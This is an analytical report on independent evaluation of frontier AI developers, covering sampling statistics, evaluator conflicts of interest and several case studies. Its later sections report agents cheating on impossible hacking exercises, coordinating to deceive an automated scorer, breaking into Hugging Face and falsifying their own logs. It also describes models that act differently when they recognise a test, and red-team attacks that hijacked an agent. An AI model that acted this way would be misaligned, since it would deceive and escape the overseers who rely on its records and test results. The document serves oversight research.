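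METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a reasonable judgement, but part of the evidence for it came from the company under assessment.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator needs deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model has improved or has learned to hide its misbehaviour, and a conventional test before release does not provide that access.

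### Do test results carry over to real use?

People use a model in far more ways than an evaluator can try. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when someone words it differently. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites research that used this weakness to design new attacks. Short testing periods make the problem worse, because evaluators need time to discover which wording, tools or sequence of steps gets the most out of a model. SecureBio's four days with Astra may have been enough to find an obvious danger, but could not rule out one that takes weeks to uncover.

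Models can also recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which was which. For a random pair of one test and one real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the experiment does not show how often models consider the question unprompted.

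Some evidence suggests that recognising a test makes models behave better. On hazardous tasks in *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. However, the tasks that look most like tests may also be the most obviously dangerous, which could explain the difference. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being tested.

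Other experiments found little or no such effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing such reasoning barely changed the answers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). It also cites a study in which the effect varied in size and direction between models. In one *SayDo* episode, a model suspected that it was being tested and that the right answer might be to refuse. It then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for test recognition by adding a fixed percentage to their results. They cannot rely on reading a model's reasoning either, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

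### What does a clean result mean?

Evaluators can avoid the problem of artificial tests by examining records of real use, but they can rarely read them all. Suppose Larkfield has ten million records of its agents' work, and in one out of every 10,000 an agent exceeded its permissions. That makes 1,000 failures. Tern reads 5,000 records that it has chosen at random. Each has a 99.99 per cent chance of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is

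0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.61.

Tern therefore has only a 39 per cent chance of finding even one of the 1,000 failures. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would have to read about 30,000 records.

In practice Tern does not know the failure rate and has to estimate it from the sample. If it finds no failures in *n* records, *R-BED* (2026) gives the upper bound on the rate, at a confidence level *c*, as

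1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*).

If a random sample of 5,000 records contains no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 0.06 per cent, or one failure in 1,670 records. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5 per cent of random samples of this size would contain no failures. Dividing three by the number of records gives approximately the same bound.

A rate of 0.06 per cent would mean about 6,000 failures in Larkfield's ten million records, six times the actual number. Tern can therefore say with some confidence that failures are uncommon, but not that there are none. This might be good enough if the failures are rude replies to customers, but not if any one of them could help someone make a biological weapon.

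Kaur shows how quickly clean test results lose their value as evidence when failures become rarer. Suppose a model produces no failures on 520 test prompts, and an evaluator wants to know which of two failure rates it has, one twice as high as the other. If the possible rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, the clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it cuts those odds by only about a quarter.

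Skilled testing can provide much stronger evidence than a larger number of ordinary prompts. Suppose a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time but a safe one only 10 per cent. If one such attempt fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, an evaluator would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much about a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. However, evaluators seldom know how often their attacks would succeed against a safe model.

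These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. Running one task 5,000 times provides much evidence about that task but little about others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that developers had published and found that the developers had counted different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Some zeros were reported without a total, which a reader needs to calculate a bound.

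The evaluator must also recognise a failure when it sees one. If Tern's reviewers miss half of the failures they read, its chance of finding at least one failure in 5,000 records falls from 39 to 22 per cent. If they find none, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 0.12 per cent.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to bound the chance that the next use of a system will produce a type of failure nobody has seen before. Testers can check the bound after every trial and stop once it is low enough, whereas stopping this way with an ordinary bound would make the result too optimistic. The basic method requires random samples of how people will actually use the system. An extension allows samples from other tasks, but testers must then know how these differ from real use.

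These calculations are not valid if Larkfield chooses the 5,000 records. The 39 per cent figure assumes that every record had the same chance of selection. If all 1,000 failures happened in an internal research tool and Larkfield supplies records only from its public product, Tern's chance of finding one is zero. A sample with no failures would then put no upper limit on the company-wide failure rate. Larkfield might choose the public product's records because they are easier to export, with no intent to deceive. If Larkfield instead tried to help by sending its most suspicious records, Tern would overestimate the rate. Tern cannot correct for either bias unless it knows how Larkfield selected the records, and reading more records selected in the same way would not help.

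Tern could instead draw record numbers at random from an index of Larkfield's logs, but it would still have to confirm that the index was complete. An AAL-2 auditor cannot rule out systems that a developer has left out, but an AAL-3 auditor could look for them by checking whether the logs account for all the computing power the company used.

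## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

A developer can bias an assessment by choosing which records the evaluator reads, and may also do so by choosing the evaluator. An evaluator that wants to work with the company again has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. No experiment has measured how strong this effect is in AI, but economists have measured it among pollution auditors in India.

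### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state pollution board. Traditionally, each factory chose its own auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, selected at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the board made several changes together:

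- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of each auditor's readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if the repeat readings showed that their reports were accurate.

The board learned almost nothing from audits under the old system. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when 59 per cent actually exceeded it. So at least 52 per cent of plants were over the limit but reported as under it. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down passing numbers rather than measuring badly.

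Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to lose from an accurate report because the board reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat later adopted random assignment in its own audit rules. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes this change to the clear recommendations and the researchers' persistence in promoting them to Indian agencies.

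The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the changes came as a package. The accuracy bonuses began only in the second year, which gives some hint of their separate effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to get used to the other changes. If most of the effect came from the repeat readings, a similar scheme for AI could let developers go on choosing and paying evaluators, as long as someone checked a sample of the evaluators' findings. Such checks would not be enough if most of the effect came from the central pool and random assignment.

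### Would the same changes work in AI?

The Gujarat result is strong evidence that honest reporting depends on who controls an auditor's next job, but much weaker evidence about how large the problem is in AI. Gujarat's auditors sold a routine service that plants had to buy, and many auditors apparently made up their numbers. Nobody has shown that an AI evaluator has done anything similar. Most leading AI evaluators are non-profits whose staff chose the work because they worry about AI, and these organizations would lose much of their influence if they became known for leniency.

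Evaluators who hope to be invited back face a subtler pressure. Those who examined the Hugging Face break-in admitted this, and readers cannot tell how much it softened their report.

Repeat measurements would be harder in AI. Particulate matter has a legal limit, and two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. But if a second evaluator attacks a model's biology filter and succeeds less often than the first, the first may have exaggerated, or the second may be less skilled. The second evaluator would also need the same access, so more people would learn the developer's secrets.

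Random checks work best when an auditor produces many findings. If inspectors repeat one reading in five, an auditor who falsifies five readings has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of them checked. An AI evaluator may produce one report a year with one main conclusion. At the same rate of checking, a misleading conclusion would go unchecked four times out of five.

Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could punish the plants. More truthful AI reports might change little if only the developer and a few interested readers saw them. Audits were mandatory for every plant in the experiment, but an AI developer that dislikes the evaluator it gets can decline to be evaluated.

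### Resident examiners at banks

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic admits that its comparison of AI evaluators to resident bank examiners is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and the examiners and their agencies have powers that AI evaluators lack. American law gives examiners access to the bank's records and lets them question its officers under oath. Their agencies can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its executives.

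Even with these powers, examiners can become too close to the banks they supervise. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review why its supervisors had failed to prevent the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and found a culture in which people deferred to the banks, feared speaking up, and weakened warnings by seeking consensus. One employee said they had seen examiners begin to take the bank's side within weeks of starting the job.

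A dispute two years later raised the same concern. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, and the Fed fired her the following May. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, and she later released secret recordings of meetings to support her account. The Fed denied pressing her and said it had fired her for poor performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, without deciding whose account was right.

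Neither Beim's interviewees nor Segarra depended on fees from a bank. Examiners can grow deferential because they see the same bankers every day, rely on them for information and may want to work for them later. Changing who pays an AI evaluator would not remove any of those pressures. But Beim's evidence came from interviews at one institution and does not show that examiners who visited only occasionally would have done better. Such examiners would have been less friendly with the banks but would also have known less about them.

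### What changed after Enron

Audits of company accounts are closer to AI audits in that the company under audit pays the auditor. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to expose. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for other services, such as consulting. That was only about half a per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who ran the account depended on it heavily.

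Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay for their own audits, but independent directors, rather than managers, must hire the auditor. Auditors cannot sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge of an audit must step aside after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. A levy on public companies and brokers funds the board, so no single audit firm or client controls its budget.

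In the early 2020s the board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in around 40 per cent of the audits they examined. That figure overstates the rate across all audits, because inspectors deliberately pick risky ones. But before 2002 the profession largely policed itself, and outsiders had no comparable figures. AI evaluation has no such overseer, so a rival or a journalist has to notice when an evaluator's work is careless or lenient.

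An overseer also has to guard against leaks by its current and former staff. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an inspector from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. A contact still at the board later sent more lists, and KPMG staff used them to improve the paperwork before inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. The equivalent in AI would be an evaluator's employee who joins a developer and knows the private test questions.

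### METR takes no fees but needs access

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from AI companies, and relies largely on donations. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. The same agreement let Anthropic review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text, so being unpaid did not by itself give METR full control over what it published.

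The companies still supply things that METR needs. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and to free use of products, whose computing costs it would otherwise have to pay, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Access to the models is probably more important, because a donor could replace the free computing but only the developer can supply an unreleased model. A pool of money like Gujarat's would not reduce this dependence unless its managers could also guarantee access.

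Some of the ties are personal. METR disclosed that it worked from a research centre that also hosted AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

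Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a firm no. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks the same rule would often disqualify METR's staff. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This last criticism is the hardest to answer, because METR could fix the other problems itself by hiring and by choosing carefully who works on which company. Clubic reports that METR already prevents researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work.

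A non-profit with a few large donors may also avoid conclusions those donors would dislike. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that evaluators have mixed funding, be able to survive the loss of any one funder, and have no AI company on their boards. It also proposes that these organisations produce all the benchmark scores that companies cite when they release models, as well as running safety tests.

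### Accenture, Goodfire and other commercial ties

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. AFP reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that it is odd for a company to announce an arrangement and say in the same announcement that it should not work this way in the long run.

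Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the evaluation fee. Since December 2025 the two companies have run a joint business group to promote Anthropic's tools to large companies, so Accenture stands to earn money when businesses trust Claude, the model it is evaluating. NPR found that neither company mentioned this possible conflict in its press release.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) requires that an evaluator hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it meets this standard, because even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would average $200 million a year, well under 1 per cent of its revenue. But Andersen could have made the same argument about Enron. A more useful question is whether the people who run the Anthropic account have any say over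 the pay and promotion of those who write the evaluations.

Hugging Face was also in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Google, a shareholder in Hugging Face, competes with Anthropic and has also invested heavily in it. Google would welcome a favourable report as an investor but might benefit from an unfavourable one as a competitor, so it is hard to say which way any bias would run.

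The funding for the work under OpenAI's four agreements is harder to trace. Mother Jones criticises the agreements at length but doesn't give their payment terms. METR's policy rules out a fee. For the other three assessors, readers need to know whether OpenAI pays, how much, and whether a later contract depends on OpenAI being satisfied with this one. Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams, which lets it influence who does the work even at an organisation it doesn't pay.

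Goodfire, which will help OpenAI study what happens inside its models during training, has a different kind of tie to the company. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. Refusing that much money counts in favour of Goodfire's motives. But Goodfire may attract another approach, and its owners would have reason to stay on good terms with the most likely buyer. Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which took part in its 2025 funding round.

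### The evaluators' open letter

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on what embedded evaluation requires. The Forum is an industry group whose chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, which later became one of OpenAI's assessors. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the letter by publication, and the number later passed 200.

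AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks all frontier developers to embed evaluators who are "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Under the letter's conditions, an AI company should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator should not accept payment or rewards that depend on its findings. The letter also asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them explain publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. It calls for openness about evaluators' methods, findings and access, and the broader terms of each evaluation.

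Accenture does not appear to meet the condition about other business, because it has a joint group with Anthropic. The demand for several evaluators addresses the risk of relying on one, which independence alone would not remove. METR has staff inside Anthropic, an agreement with OpenAI and a report covering four developers, so a blind spot at METR could affect what the public learns about most of the leading companies.

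The letter's rule on payment is weaker than the Gujarat evidence would justify. It rules out fees that depend on findings but not a flat fee from the developer. Plants in Gujarat got false readings without offering an explicit bonus for them; their power to choose the next year's auditor was enough. Imagine that Larkfield, the invented developer, pays the Tern Institute $500,000 a year whatever it finds, which the rule allows. If a mild report gives Tern a 90 per cent chance of another contract and a harsh one a 50 per cent chance, honestly reporting harsh findings costs Tern 40 per cent of $500,000, or $200,000, on average.

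### Alternatives to payment by the developer

In a CNBC interview about who should fund evaluators, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that "the problem, as always, is money". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that it was still undecided who should fund evaluators, how much access they would have and to whom they would report.

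A pooled levy would make developers pay for evaluation without letting any of them pay its own evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes such a fund and warns that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on regular contracts from one company, and that some may hold equity or receive bonuses tied to a company's results. Developers could easily afford the levy. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more. One a year for each of the six companies that signed the White House document would cost perhaps $6 million to $10 million in total, a small fraction of the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to spend.

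If the developers appointed the pooled fund's managers, or could stop contributing whenever they disliked a report, evaluators would still depend on the companies they evaluate. Banking shows what can happen when firms pay a common supervisor but can also switch to another. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency that depended on fees from the firms it oversaw and that many considered lenient. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the agency. A levy on AI developers would have to be compulsory, and a developer that disliked one evaluator should not be able to switch to another.

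Having a third party assign evaluators would stop developers from shopping for them. But drawing at random from a long list would often produce a worse evaluator, because only a few organisations can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons. The assigning body could instead choose from a short list of qualified organisations and let the developer object to one only for a stated reason, such as a tie to a competitor. Rotating evaluators regularly would limit friendships, but each new team would spend its first weeks learning how the company works. A compromise is to keep an experienced team for several years and have a different evaluator check some of its conclusions. These checks would also provide the equivalent of Gujarat's repeat readings that AI evaluation lacks.

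Rules meant to protect secrets can make an evaluator more dependent on the company it evaluates. Reuters described a ban on working inside two companies at once. A small evaluator that accepted such a ban might have nobody else to work for, and could go out of business if it lost that one company.

Government funding would end evaluators' dependence on developers' money and could come with legal powers. But politicians can cut a budget or appoint a sympathetic director, and governments have reason to want favourable findings when AI investment is driving growth. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" that autumn. Public pay scales also make hiring harder, because developers can offer the same people several times as much. Public employees can become deferential too, as the New York Fed's examiners did.

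Insurers might make better clients because they lose money when an evaluation is too favourable. Suppose an insurer covers Larkfield for up to $100 million, and an audit would show whether the yearly chance of a full claim is 1 or 3 per cent. Expected claims are then $1 million or $3 million a year, so a falsely reassuring audit costs the insurer $2 million a year on average. This incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because an accident that did $10 billion of damage would still cost the insurer only $100 million, and it would decide how much to spend on prevention based on that smaller sum. Insurers also have no reason to publish what they learn. Freedman (2026), whose non-profit Fathom has pushed for laws on independent verification, expects a proposed federal bill to create a market for verifiers first and for insurers eventually.

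Accreditation would restrict who can call themselves an evaluator without changing how evaluators are paid. An accrediting body could test competence, enforce rules on conflicts of interest and, if it inspected past work, withdraw approval from evaluators who had been lenient. In the Larkfield example, a harsh report cost Tern $200,000 on average. If a lenient one carried a 20 per cent chance of losing an accreditation worth $2 million, leniency would cost $400,000 on average, making honesty cheaper. But accreditation would add paperwork that large consulting firms can absorb more easily than small non-profits, and it would risk standardising methods while evaluators are still inventing them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, is working on auditing standards that an accreditor could eventually use.

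### Too few people to be strict

Each of these rules shrinks an already small pool of evaluators. Freedman told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met the companies' staff during their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend or former colleague at a frontier developer might leave evaluators who were independent but could not spot a badly designed test.

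People move in both directions between AI companies and the field of outside auditing. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before campaigning for outside audits of AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and one of his co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing*, took a senior job at OpenAI in June 2026. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry, which can change people's incentives without anyone noticing. American professors of economics, philosophy and political science have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. This comparison covers academics, but evaluators' skills are even closer to what the companies want.

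A cooling-off period would make evaluators wait before joining a company they had assessed. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year, and Sarbanes-Oxley imposes a similar delay on auditors who want a top financial post at a client. In AI, such a rule would cover most of the well-paid jobs evaluators are qualified for, so some people would avoid evaluation work. The employer or a common fund could pay evaluators during the waiting period. At $300,000 a person, two departures a year from a team of six would cost $600,000, about the price of a basic audit.

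Banning evaluators from hiring developers' former employees would do more harm than banning the reverse. Former employees know where a developer keeps its records and which questions its staff find awkward, and a field this small can hardly do without them. Requiring them to sell their shares and stay off assessments of their old employer for a year or two would deal with the clearest conflicts while losing much less expertise. During that time, a former OpenAI engineer could evaluate Anthropic, if the companies weren't too worried about leaks to allow it.

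## Have outside findings changed what developers do?

An independent, skilled and well-informed evaluator can still change nothing, because the developer usually decides what to do about a finding. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are publicly documented well enough to trace a finding to the developer's response and any later change. It is often harder to establish whether anyone outside the company checked the change.

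### Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites.

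CAISI's testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They later got past those protections by combining the flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A team that knew only conventional computer security might have stopped at the first conclusion. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

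From May 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. When the institute got past the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute attacked them again.

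The institute's testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining the filters that detect dangerous requests. By the end, the institute considered the whole system substantially stronger. Its testers could still find attacks that worked across many dangerous requests, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who did the same.

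An outsider therefore checked the biological safeguards after the repairs. OpenAI's announcement mentions no similar retest by CAISI, so the only evidence for the one-day fix is the company's own statement. OpenAI also chose which successes to include in the announcement, although either government could have contradicted a false account of its work.

VentureBeat reported that other outside testers' findings also led to fixes before ChatGPT Agent's launch. Such findings are relatively easy to act on because a working attack is hard to dispute. Both OpenAI and its customers wanted the flaws fixed, and OpenAI could do so without withdrawing the product or slowing the development of the next one.

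### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

It is harder to get a developer to act on a finding that its safety argument is weak. METR made such a finding when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A model that can do research by itself could speed up work on hazardous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe in this way was very low.

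Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work and those tests could no longer rule much out. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent.

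Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that questioning only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results, although the summaries it saw gave no sign of strong pressure.

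METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions. In the original review, METR judged the report as it stood, and in the updated review it assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

| METR's objection | Seriousness | In the updated review |
|---|---|---|
| The report counts a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Removed |
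| The report leaves out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools | Minor | Removed |
| The lowest possible answer covers everything from 0 to 50 per cent | Significant | Kept |
| Staff are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Kept |
| AI could greatly speed up research before it fully automates it | Significant | Kept |
| The report assumes without argument that AI research will be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | Kept |
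| The survey's wording and the follow-up messages may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor | Kept |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Kept |

The two expected corrections would make the report describe its survey accurately but would not make the survey better evidence. Anthropic could change a sentence in days, but meeting the other objections would have required a new survey or a different argument. METR suggested adding an answer option such as "less than 1 per cent", surveying more people in neutral language, and tracking early signs of faster progress, such as more efficient training methods.

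METR had assessed the expected corrections before they appeared. It thought the public report would match its updated review in content and promised a further review if the changes affected its opinion. The two organisations had followed a similar procedure in March, when METR (2026) reviewed both the original and a revised version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model.

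METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The weakness of Anthropic's argument still mattered, because the same survey could produce the same reassuring result for a later model that was close to the threshold.

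Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR said it wanted future agreements to let the developer redact sensitive information but not block a review.

METR's review covered only one of the dangers in Anthropic's February report, so its agreement in the spring was not approval of the whole report. It did not examine the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, for instance. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is commentary on the next report, notes that Anthropic retrospectively revised a rating for chemical and biological risk because of the gap.

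### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face break-in

Two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR warned in its Frontier Risk Report of small rogue deployments. OpenAI first reported in July that a model had searched for secret information it could use to cheat on a test. An outside investigation then found that the incident was larger and stranger than OpenAI had described.

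OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended each to work in isolation. The creators of the exercises had not realised that some were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another's activity on a shared internal service and turned the service into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

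Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise. They did not trust this shortcut because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of them then divided up the job of deceiving the scorer. While it was active, one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to learn something for the group.

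The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Its main aim seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. An agent that can edit its logs can mislead anyone who oversees it by reading them.

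Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did this work in their six days at OpenAI. Until the last of their three visits, they thought an agent's name, which appeared throughout the agents' messages, referred to a phase of the project. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote, as Mother Jones reported, that the AI agents they used to read the transcripts often produced analyses that were wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

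Some of the findings are therefore more secure than others. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board itself. The estimate that about 60 per cent of the board's traffic at the height of the attack concerned Hugging Face depends on how software classified the messages. The account of the agents' motives depends on how people and AI interpreted the agents' reasoning. The investigators also knew that their data left out a small part of the activity.

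OpenAI's most visible response during the investigation was to fill the gaps in the transcripts, which the outside investigators said greatly improved their report. OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August, the same day as the investigators (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work, but they had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims.

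The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's planned repairs, earlier incidents during training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, because these were outside the agreed scope. In July METR had argued that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's countermeasures would remove them. The Decoder reported METR's estimate that this could take weeks or months. In six days the investigators reconstructed much of what the agents did, but the public still had to trust OpenAI about whether it could happen again.

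Other work came closer to checking the repairs. The summer pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring found several new weaknesses, but it began before the Hugging Face investigation and was not designed to verify the repairs. METR's November assignment at OpenAI could reveal causes in training that the summer investigators had no time to look for. California has sued OpenAI over the break-in.

### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

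METR had objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and this objection became much more important in the autumn. Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster. But the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of this work, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before because its best tests were no longer informative.

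METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. On 5 November, it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published its own measurement of the acceleration the same day.

For this measurement, METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 staff. It relied partly on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure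 were 1.3 or 3 times.

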